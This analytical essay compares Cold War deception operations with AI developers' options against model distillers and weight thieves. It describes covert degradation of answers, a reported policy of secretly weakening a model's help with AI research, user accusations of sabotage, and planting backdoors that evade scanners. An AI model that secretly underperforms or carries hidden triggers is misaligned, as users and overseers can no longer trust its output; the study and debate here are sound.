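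The cables describe the hotel meeting differently. Merlin had noticed that the parts list included items missing from the drawings. The laboratory replied that it had left them out on purpose, to suggest a designer who knew the parts were necessary but not how to make them. emptywheel's *Merlin*, a critical reading of the trial evidence, points out that the other Russian also had questions about the plans, and accuses the government of blurring the difference between incomplete plans and flawed ones. The cables show that two engineers who knew Russian designs thought something looked odd, but not that either man found a planted flaw.

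Risen's claim that the letter warned the Iranians is weaker. The letter said they would need to ask some practical questions and pay for the answers. Almost the same words appear in a draft that Merlin gave the CIA in January 2000, and headquarters wanted the final version to say openly that the plans were incomplete. So the passage was part of the sales pitch the CIA had been editing. Merlin told the court that Risen was wrong to say he had second thoughts about the mission, according to AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial*. He admitted departing from his instructions, for example by leaving an email address instead of an American postal address.

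Merlin left the package in a mailbox at Iran's mission in Vienna in early March 2000. The CIA titled its cable "Mission accomplished". In May it learned that the Iranians had sent the package to Iran by courier. They never contacted Merlin, and nothing in the public record shows that they built anything from the plans, wasted time on them or learned from them. The CIA had hoped to find out whether Iranian engineers adopted the design, because the plans contained terms and parts specific enough to reveal it. If it did find out, it has kept the answer secret. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. If so, its engineers had the plans for about three and a half years before then, but nobody has credited the plans with causing the halt.

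### The government's answer at the Sterling trial

Jeffrey Sterling had been Merlin's case officer at the CIA. The government accused him of leaking the operation to Risen, which he denied. A jury convicted him on all nine counts in January 2015, as DW reported, though the verdict doesn't settle whether the operation was wise. In 2017 an appeals court ruled that prosecutors had not proved they brought the charge about Merlin's letter in the right district, but it found sufficient evidence for the other charges, according to Justia's *United States v. Sterling* (2017).

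In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2015), prosecutors nevertheless defended the operation at length. They rejected Risen's account of a rogue operation, and said that senior officials had reviewed and approved it and that the CIA had used the programme against other countries. Condoleezza Rice, a former national security adviser, testified that it was "one of the only levers" the president had against the Iranian programme. Walter C. said that the guiding principle was to do no harm, and that Iranian scientists could never have made a working weapon from the plans. The laboratory had judged the design at least twenty years too advanced for a beginner, and useless in a first weapon even without the sabotage.

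That last argument is a good one, because true content helps a rival only if the rival can use it. But the CIA's reasoning about Iran's abilities was inconsistent. Its cover story depended on Iran's attempts to recruit Russian weapons scientists, and the laboratory said the flaws in the plans would defeat Iran's experts even if Russians helped them. Yet an official cleared the plans for export partly on the grounds that Iran had only a "very remote" chance of obtaining the missing specifications. As emptywheel argues, a country that can hire Russian weapons engineers may have a better chance than that.

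Sterling had told the Senate intelligence committee that a Russian scientist working for Iran could spot the errors in the plans, according to emptywheel's *DOJ Can't Keep Its Spin Straight in the Sterling Case* (2015). Prosecutors said he made up this worry after losing a legal fight with the CIA. He may have had a grudge, but he could still have been right about the errors.

If Iran could compare the fake with a Pakistani design or show it to a Russian expert, it was more likely to find the flaws. But it was also less likely to learn much from the true parts, because it had other ways to get that knowledge. The worst target for this kind of deception is a country with one knowledgeable adviser and no other blueprints, because it may spot the flaws and still learn a lot from the true parts.

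The trial itself created another problem. Norman Solomon, a writer who opposed the prosecution, argued in 2015 that it would probably lead the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to re-examine American claims about Iran's weapons work. His concern is reasonable whatever one thinks of Sterling, because a government that plants false nuclear documents on a country may later have to persuade inspectors that the documents they find there are real.

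### The sabotaged pumps

Iran and Libya bought equipment for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, through a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. In 2003 and 2004, IAEA inspectors in both countries found vacuum pumps that looked sound but did not work properly. They traced the pumps from Pfeiffer Vacuum, a German manufacturer, to Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, according to Space War's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*, a summary of a New York Times report.

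The Institute for Science and International Security's *Eli Lake's New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources* adds that the German magazine *Focus* reported in 2005 on seven such pumps, which Pfeiffer had sold to American national laboratories in 2000. One reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz through a trading company in Dubai. The institute praises such sabotage as a way to delay secret nuclear programmes, but no public source says how long the pumps delayed either country.

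It is also unclear who delivered them. Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N-supplies, says NYT* reports that the CIA paid $10 million to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers in Khan's network, and that they helped supply sabotaged equipment. The institute doubts this, because the Tinners were facing prosecution in Switzerland and had a reason to exaggerate their services. One son, Urs, said he had falsified centrifuge components, but the institute's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* notes that he was still insisting on quality control in March 2002.

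Critics also question the decision to leave Khan's network running. Collins and Frantz, in *Fallout*, describe the CIA knowingly ignoring the network for more than 25 years while it sold nuclear equipment and expertise to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If American officials needed the network to deliver faulty pumps, they also had to let it deliver working parts.

Iran learned that some of its equipment was bad. The institute blames a muddled American intervention in the Swiss case, which led to the release of secret details and "tipped off Iran". The Jerusalem Post's *US sabotaging Iran nukes* reported that in January 2007 the head of Iran's nuclear agency said someone had "manipulated" equipment at Natanz, where an explosion had destroyed 50 centrifuges. He had a motive to say so, since sabotage is a less embarrassing explanation than bad engineering.

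Little is known about how Iran changed its inspections afterwards. In 2012 an Iranian member of parliament said that the country's experts had found small explosives in equipment from the German company Siemens before anyone used it. Siemens denied supplying the programme. If the story is true, Iran was by then opening up equipment it bought, but the claim could equally have been propaganda. American prosecutors told the judge that foreign governments might take countermeasures now that Merlin had been exposed.

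### How the four deceptions differ

| Deception | True content passed | How the target could find the flaw | Could it repair the flaw? | Reason to try harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve-gas papers | Genuine documents and formulas | By trying to make the agent | Possibly, or it could find another agent | Yes, because the Americans seemed to have succeeded |
| Germ-weapon reports | Apparently little technical content | Only by proving that no secret programme existed | There was no design to repair | Yes, because the Americans seemed to be cheating |
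| Merlin's plans | Most of an authentic Russian design | By expert review or by comparison with other plans | American experts repaired part of it in three months | Little, because Iran was already interested |
| Vacuum pumps | Almost none | By running or dismantling a pump | Yes, with a replacement | Little, except to inspect purchases |

The germ-weapon reports may have done the most harm, even though they revealed the least true information. A committee that checks only how much truth a fake contains would have approved them easily. It would also need to consider what the target will do if it believes the fake. A rival who believes in a false design may waste years on it, but one who believes its enemy is about to gain a terrible weapon may start a crash programme, most of which will be real research.

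The pumps avoid both problems. Iran already knew what a vacuum pump was for, so it learned nothing about enrichment from a broken one and gained no new reason to want a bomb. But the pumps have a limited effect because Iran could buy another. Flawed plans can do more damage because engineers may keep working from them for years, but only if the plans contain enough accurate information to keep the engineers interested.

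### When delay is worth some leakage

Defenders of these operations reply that a delay can be worth giving the target some true information. Rice in effect made this argument in her testimony. A president with few ways to slow a nuclear programme may reasonably accept an imperfect one.

A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose that a false design delays a rival by three years if the rival fails to repair it, and saves the rival one year if it succeeds. Let r be the chance of a successful repair. The expected delay is

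3 × (1 − r) − 1 × r = 3 − 4r years,

which is positive as long as r is below 75%. That looks like a comfortable margin. But a country that gets a nuclear weapon a year early may do far more harm than a year's delay does good. If the defender counts each year gained by the rival as five times as important as each year lost, the deception pays only when 3 × (1 − r) is greater than 5 × r, so r has to be below 37.5%.

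The delay also has to be useful. Three extra years are valuable if they give sanctions or negotiations time to work, or let the defender build a defence. They are worth much less if the rival just reaches the same goal later. The defender has to weigh the delay against the time and effort it spent. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Leak trial of CIA whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling* notes that the Americans spent three and a half years preparing their first offer to Iran. The test team's time is five months in that account and in the trial testimony, but three months in the CIA's cable.

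The pumps easily pass this test, because replacing a bad pump saved the buyer nothing. Whether Merlin's plans pass depends on r, which nobody outside Iran could measure. Within months, the laboratory's own experts had repaired enough of the design to run it on a bench, so the CIA was relying on Iran's engineers to do much worse even with years to work on it.

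## Altered answers for rivals who copy a model through its outputs

AI developers already have to choose between blocking and misleading rivals who copy a model through its outputs rather than by breaking in. A company that wants to distil a stronger model opens accounts, asks the model millions of questions and trains its own model on the replies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such operation, which had begun by early July 2026. The operators manipulated ordinary exchanges so that the model reproduced its protected reasoning, the working-out that OpenAI keeps out of the final answer. They did this without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

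A distiller of this kind still counts as an intruder because it has no right to the access. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, and its terms forbid customers to use them to build competing models. The distiller collects only what the developer's model writes, so the developer has much more control over what it receives than the CIA had over what reached Line X. The developer can also alter the answers without leaving a hostile service inside its network, which avoids the biggest drawback of feeding.

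### The scale of the copying

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total of about 16 million averages roughly 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might reach that in a few weeks, so volume alone would not have exposed most of the accounts. Anthropic looked for signs of coordination, such as shared payment methods, matching timing, and variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

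The companies wanted more than Claude's answers. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished reply and write it out step by step, which produces examples that can teach another model how to reason. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could guide its own model's training.

Banning accounts worked badly against the distillers because they bought access from resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

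On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. It reports that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

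Some of the advisory's details need caution. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was on sale until later in 2025. It also describes the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies inferred this, without direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

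China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The American companies making the complaint themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers for training on copyrighted work without permission, according to Johnson (2026), in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

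### What the agencies recommend

The advisory recommends that developers detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that they gain less from copying. For example, according to SecureWorld, the model could reason in less depth, reach the right answer by a different correct route, or vary its style. Hsiao (2026) adds in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the advice applies to requests the developer judges malicious with high confidence.

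The agencies want the developer to keep the change secret from the account holder, because a distiller that learned it was getting weaker answers could switch to another account or provider. They make an exception for AI safety researchers and outside evaluators, whom the developer should inform.

This is much milder than what the CIA says it did to the Soviet Union. An answer with shallower reasoning is still true, and a rival that trains on it gets a weaker model rather than a dangerous one. The fifth condition, that the harm stays with the rival, is therefore easier to meet. The fourth is harder to meet, because the distiller still learns from every correct answer, and copying may remain well worthwhile after a small reduction in quality.

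The exception for researchers is sensible but hard to apply. An evaluator sends large numbers of similar questions, much as a distiller does, so the developer has to know who the evaluators are. If it keeps a list, distillers will try to get onto it. Anthropic has already tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

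### How a distiller could notice

The agencies warn that the Chinese companies run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures" and automatically switch routes when a developer blocks one. The simplest test for altered answers is to include some questions whose answers the distiller already knows.

Suppose that a model normally gets 90% of such questions right and that the altered version gets 80%. The distiller sends 400 questions through a suspect account and another 400 through one it trusts. Chance alone would typically make the two scores differ by about

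√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 400) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of ten points would be obvious. If the developer lowers accuracy by only one point, the distiller needs about 30,000 questions through each account to be equally sure. That is still less than 2% of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot.

A developer that makes its model's answers wrong more often will probably not fool a careful distiller for long. It has a better chance if it keeps the final answers right and only makes the reasoning less useful for training. Even then, the distiller can compare the output with answers from several companies' models and with conversations that other people have had with those models. It can buy these conversations, which Martindale describes as hard to stop.

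### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, describes the best-known method for degrading copies of a model while keeping its answers useful. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Often several tokens would serve a reader about equally well, and the method favours those that would least improve a copy trained on the output, or would even make it worse.

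The developer does not know what model the rival is training, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. Let θ be the proxy's weights, and let ℓ(θ) measure how badly it does at some task, such as a set of mathematics problems. If somebody trained the proxy on a token x, its weights would move a small step, of size η, in the direction that makes x more likely. The harm done by that step is

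Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p(x; θ)) − ℓ(θ).

p(x; θ) is the probability the proxy gives to x after the text so far, and ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the weights most quickly increases the quantity that follows it. If Δ(x) is positive, learning from x makes the proxy worse at the task.

Nobody could afford to calculate this directly, because the developer would have to retest the proxy on the whole task for every token in the vocabulary, at every step of every answer. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They calculate once, in advance, the direction g = ∇ℓ(θ) in which the proxy gets worse at the task fastest. They then save a second copy of the proxy, shifted slightly in that direction, and compare the probabilities that the two copies give to each token:

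Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] ÷ ε,

where ε is a very small number. If the worsened copy likes a token more than the original does, then training on that token pushes a student towards the worsened copy. For very small steps the shortcut gives the same ranking of tokens as the full calculation, since both measure how far the direction that favours x agrees with the direction that harms the proxy. It needs only two runs of a small model for each token written.

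The teacher, meaning the model that the rival wants to copy, then picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(x) ÷ τ + λΔ̂(x)).

The first term depends on the teacher's own probabilities, p_T, and the temperature, τ. A higher temperature makes the teacher's output more random. The second term adds the harm to a copy, weighted by λ.

In an invented example with τ = 1, the teacher would ordinarily write "so" 60% of the time, "then" just under 40% of the time, and a nonsense word one time in 10,000. The estimated harm Δ̂ is −0.5 for "so", 0.5 for "then" and 1 for the nonsense word. With λ = 2, the teacher writes "then" 83% of the time and the nonsense word still less than one time in 1,000. The text is just as good for the reader but worse for training a copy. With λ = 10, the nonsense word appears nearly 4% of the time, and the text starts to become incoherent.

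### What the method costs

Savani and colleagues tested the method on school and competition mathematics, with a teacher of 7 billion parameters (individual weights) and a student of 3 billion. They compared it with raising the teacher's temperature, which also makes its reasoning less useful for training. Raising the temperature left the student scoring lower than before distillation only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. Antidistillation sampling did the same while the teacher still got 70% right. A rival copying the teacher this way would have paid for answers that made its own model worse. The proxy and the student came from different model families, which suggests the method may work even when a developer doesn't know what model its rival is training.

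But 70% is below the teacher's full ability. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) re-examined the method and found that when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20%, the student's fell by about 40%. That trade-off would be good if only people trying to copy the model used it, but paying customers would not accept the teacher's loss of accuracy, and a distiller with a few hundred test questions would notice it. The paper therefore concentrates on settings in which the teacher stays highly accurate, as the method has little practical use outside them.

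Later researchers have tried to make the alterations harder to see. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that accuracy is too narrow a test, because a model can reach the right answer through reasoning that customers would not want to read. It aims to keep the reasoning fluent as well. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats the problem as a game between a developer who alters the reasoning and a distiller who looks for alterations. Its method changes only a few influential parts of the reasoning and leaves the rest coherent.

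Small changes may also have small effects. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that swapping 30 tokens in a passage of reasoning did little to stop distillation. A more thorough rewriting cut the student's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, to about 10%, close to random guessing. *Hiding in Plain Sight* relies on choosing the right few places to change, which may explain why its researchers are more hopeful about small changes. The developer faces the same trade-off as people who write false patents and weapon plans, because larger changes do more harm but are easier to find.

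A distiller may also be able to repair the damage. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths. The researchers trained a student on the altered reasoning, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for right answers. The defence broke easily. The student had only half a billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to large models. It is still a bad sign for the defence because the accused companies already use reinforcement learning. Anthropic says some of them collected tens of thousands of practice tasks from Claude for that purpose, and altered reasoning does not spoil a task whose answer the distiller can check.

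All these methods also assume that the distiller can see the model's reasoning. A developer that can hide the reasoning has less need to poison it.

### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic has mostly taken that simpler course. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens.

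The reasoning is worth protecting because rivals can train a better copy on it than on the answers. Xu (许) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that in Anthropic's own tests a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. A model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore removes a substantial part of what a distiller gains, but the copy still solves most of the tasks.

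Xu describes three layers of defence:

- New accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation with the latest models, which distillers had done to make repeated attempts at drawing out the reasoning. Older models cannot read the newer models' reasoning either.
- Software classifiers look for requests that try to extract reasoning and block them. They have stopped people who asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it between special tags.
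- Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits on use, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. It gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning away distillers.

All of these measures withhold or block. Xu doesn't describe giving distillers misleading answers, so the fall of 90 to 99% is evidence for blocking rather than for the alterations the agencies had recommended a month earlier. The figure is also Anthropic's own estimate and excludes any extraction the company hasn't detected. Some distillers may have moved to competitors' models with weaker protection, as Anthropic warned they could.

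Anthropic may also use deception in Claude Code, its programming tool, which reportedly includes decoy tool definitions (descriptions of functions that do not exist) so that a copier would train on them. The company does not mention decoys in its February post. It says only that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Those safeguards could include decoys, altered answers or neither.

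Blocking a distiller requires fewer of the five conditions than misleading it does. A distiller that gets none of the model's reasoning is worse off whether or not it understands why. The agencies are right to object that a distiller that knows it is blocked will try another way, but charging for each failed attempt makes finding one expensive.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

By then Anthropic had tried secretly altering answers, though for people building AI models rather than for distillers. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's safety measures. Anthropic said in the card that the model would give deliberately weakened help with frontier model development, such as work on the systems that train large models or on AI chip design, and that users would not be told.

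Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the passage, which lists three methods Anthropic could use: changing the user's prompt before the model reads it, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction (a "steering vector"), or using a version with slightly retrained weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic.

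According to the card, the limits on AI development were separate from the defence against distillation, and only those limits were hidden from users. When the model's classifiers detected an attempt at distillation, or a risky request in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice.

Anthropic said it set the limits because its models might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which the company later explained why it had hidden them. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way round it, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. By hiding the safeguard, Anthropic could target it more narrowly, release the model sooner and affect few innocent users.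 Three months later, the security agencies gave much the same reason for secrecy.

Critics objected within hours. Lambert argued that a model which becomes less capable without telling its user is itself misaligned, and that the policy looked more like a way to protect Anthropic's lead than a safety measure. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic kept using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared that medical researchers would get worse help whenever their work involved AI.

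On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Requests that triggered the safeguard would now go openly to Opus 4.8, as in the other restricted fields. The company warned that users might see more false alarms as a result.

The objections to hiding the limits from researchers apply less strongly to distillers. A researcher who opens an account honestly and pays for it expects the model either to help or to refuse, while a company that has opened thousands of accounts under false names has a much weaker claim to an explanation. So one can think that Anthropic was wrong in June and the agencies were right in September, as long as the developer can tell researchers from distillers.

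### Honest users who look like distillers

Altering only distillers' answers is hard even with a low error rate. Suppose a developer has 100 million honest accounts and 24,000 that belong to distillers, the number Anthropic reported in February. Its software catches 80% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly suspects 0.1% of the honest ones. It then alters the answers sent to 19,200 distillers' accounts and 100,000 honest ones, so about five in six of the accounts that get worse answers are honest. For 99% of the suspected accounts to belong to distillers, the software could misjudge only about two honest accounts in a million.

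Anthropic's classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to Xu. If the rate were 0.1% for each request and errors were independent, an honest customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The 0.03% of traffic in the Fable 5 case would be 300,000 requests in every billion, although some of those would be ones Anthropic meant to catch.

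The mistakes would fall most often on people who send many similar requests, because they are the most likely to look like distillers. They include evaluators, academic researchers and companies processing large collections of documents. Some may be distilling with permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says it is particularly hard to discourage dishonest uses of distillation without also discouraging honest ones.

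Altered answers can harm other people even when a developer correctly identifies the accounts that distillers use. The resellers mix distillers' requests with those of other customers, so a developer that alters every answer to a reseller's accounts also misleads people who only wanted cheap access to Claude. These customers may be breaking the developer's rules, perhaps without knowing it, but they are not training a rival model. A programmer among them may put the weakened code into a product.

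A block is better for innocent users than a secret alteration because they can tell they have been blocked. They can complain, rephrase the request or use another model, and their complaints show the developer where its detection software goes wrong. Somebody who gets a secretly weakened answer has no reason to complain, so the developer loses that check on its error rate. Its staff would have to review a sample of suspected accounts instead, and they may also be unable to tell someone evaluating the model from someone copying it.

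Publicity also gives heavy users grounds to wonder whether a developer is secretly giving them worse answers, a problem SecureWorld noted as soon as the agencies published their advice. Soviet ministries may have had a similar worry about their stolen chips, but these users are the developer's own customers.

In November 2026 several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder, said that Claude models would try to sabotage AI research "at every stage", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). He said he had built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" that passed Claude's work to other companies' models. Edwin Wee Arbus of Anthropic replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and that it sometimes makes mistakes.

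Ordinary error is enough to explain what Schirano described, since every model makes mistakes in difficult research and a second model will often find some of them. But a single customer cannot tell a mistake from deliberate weakening by looking at the answer. An outside group could test the accusation by giving Claude many pairs of equally hard programming tasks, with one task in each pair presented as AI research and the other as something else. Graders who don't know which is which would then count the errors.

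## Decoy models and false research for an intruder inside the network

A distiller sees only a model's outputs, but an intruder inside the developer's network can copy the model itself, its training data and the research notes behind it. The developer could therefore plant false versions of any of these. The intruder would usually be working for a rival AI laboratory, or for a state that can call on one. Such a laboratory has experts and large computers, and will test a stolen model or method before committing a year of work to it.

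### A weaker model passed off as the best one

Suppose the developer labels a mediocre model as its most advanced and leaves the weights where the intruder will look. The rival copies the weights and runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. If the developer's best model would get 85% right and the decoy gets 65%, a few hundred questions will show the difference within hours. Training the decoy on the answers to well-known benchmarks would not help for long, because the rival can write new questions.

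The rival can also buy access to the developer's public product and compare it with the stolen model. A secret successor that does worse than the product would be an obvious fake. So a decoy presented as the developer's best model has to be at least as good as the product, and leaving it for a thief means giving away weights that the developer spends heavily to protect.

A decoy model file filled with meaningless numbers would give nothing away, but it would fail as soon as the rival ran it. A decoy server with no model behind it may still fool an intruder who only sends it a few requests. *InferD* (2026) describes servers of this kind, which deliberately leave out a real model because one was judged unsuitable for studying how attackers approach AI servers.

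A more modest label is easier to believe. An older model labeled as old, or an early version of the next model labeled as unfinished, would score about as well as the rival expects. The rival might even spend weeks completing the unfinished model's training. But both are real models, which the rival can run freely, strip of their restrictions and retrain for its own purposes. The rival can also study them, since weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

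The age of a decoy model affects both how attractive it is to an intruder and how much harm its theft would do. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, puts American developers about seven months ahead of Chinese ones in 2026. A decoy much older than seven months would give the best Chinese laboratory little that it lacked, while a newer one would be a real advance.

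It is easier to make a strong model look weak than to make a weak one look strong. *AuditBench* (2026), a paper on tools for finding hidden behaviours in models, describes an exercise in which investigators who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that were concealing their abilities. A developer might therefore disguise its real flagship as a failed experiment, in the hope that a thief would leave it alone. This would be a gamble, because a thief who took the weights anyway could retrain the model and end up with a working flagship. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) notes that training on a few correct examples is enough to unlock abilities hidden behind a password.

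### A capable model with a planted flaw

The developer could instead leave a good model that contains a hidden trigger. In 2024 Anthropic showed that such triggers can survive ordinary safety training. Since then researchers have become much better at finding them, especially when they have the model's files, as a thief would.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it activates. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a hidden behaviour, and the scanner gets them to repeat fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. A partial or misspelt trigger often activates the behaviour, so the searcher doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

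The scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response triggers and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a stolen model contains such a trigger. A clean scan lowers that estimate to about 3%. But a developer who has studied the scanner can plant a flaw it is likely to miss. If the scanner misses that flaw 80% of the time, a clean scan lowers the rival's estimate only to about 17%.

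Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss triggers a developer has added to identify its own model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model with a planted interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated passages related to the planted behaviour, a very weak signal. The paper's own method picked out politically sensitive Chinese topics as the largest anomaly in a public Qwen model, so it can also find behaviour that a company seems to have trained in for its own reasons.

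Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase in the weights, without running the model, in all 14 ordinary cases on two kinds of small model. When the planter knew how the test worked and adapted to it, the test failed in all 16 cases. Whoever moves last seems to have the advantage. A developer can prepare for every method published before the theft but cannot change the flaw afterwards, while the rival can keep trying new methods for as long as it has the file.

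Some planted behaviours are subtler than a response to a phrase. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) started from 13 models that the AuditBench team had trained to have hidden tendencies. It first checked whether each tendency appeared in more than half of the responses to prompts meant to bring it out, and far more often than in an ordinary model. Only seven of the 13 models passed. The paper's new method for uncovering hidden behaviours worked on all seven. The six failures are also discouraging for a developer, because they suggest that it is hard to plant a behaviour that appears dependably when it should.

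The rival may not need to find the trigger if it can suppress the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examined models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German on a trigger. Patterns in their internal activity separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, and switching off some of these patterns suppressed the language switch. The researchers knew the triggers, which a thief would not. But *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes monitors that detected when a model was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger, and a form of retraining that made removal more successful. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes another way to remove unknown triggers.

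Most of these experiments used models far smaller than a frontier developer's, so nobody knows how well the methods would work on a stolen frontier model. A more basic problem is that if the flaw needs a special input, somebody has to supply that input to a machine inside the rival's laboratory. A flaw that appears in ordinary work avoids this, but it will probably appear in the rival's tests too.

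### A model that misleads whoever strips its safeguards

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, has tested a planted flaw as a defence. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can download the model and, within minutes, undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Russinovich trained eight of these open-weight models to behave normally until somebody did this, and then to answer questions about chemical and biological hazards with plausible instructions that don't work.

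Seven of the eight models met the targets he had set in advance. Between 51% and 90% of their answers contained a fatal error, 27 to 84 percentage points more than without the defence. In most cases, an automatic grader that could not check correctness rated the false answers about as good as those of an undefended model. The models kept nearly all their ability on ordinary tasks.

This is the best evidence that a model can mislead a person who has full control of its weights, but it also shows how such a person might recover. With repeated sampling, one model produced a fully correct answer to 8% of the test questions and another to 63%. Information from an outside source cut the first model's share of answers with fatal errors from 83% to 30%. The defence is worthless if the attacker can get a clean copy of the same model, so a second foothold in the network could defeat it. Innocent people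 may also come across an altered model and believe what it writes.

A rival laboratory would probably want a stolen flagship model for programming and research rather than for weapons recipes. Russinovich's defence does not alter those abilities, because honest users would not want the model without them. If a developer did spoil them, the model would fail the rival's first week of tests.

The timing also favours a rival that steals the model, because the model works from the first day and the flaw may cause a failure only later. Suppose the model is worth $20 million a month to the rival, and the flaw has a 30% chance of escaping detection and eventually costing the rival $200 million. The expected loss is $60 million, which the rival earns back in three months of use. The developer could raise the expected loss by planting a more damaging flaw, but that would also increase the risk of harm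 to others.

### False settings, failures and breakthroughs

A developer that doesn't want to give up a working model can leave false research instead. It could alter the settings in a genuine training recipe, invent a negative result, or describe a method that works in small trials but fails at full scale.

Altered settings are the easiest of these to catch. Engineers usually try several values of an important setting on a small model before starting a large run, so they are likely to find a better value than the one in the stolen recipe. The rival loses a little time and keeps the rest of the recipe, which is genuine.

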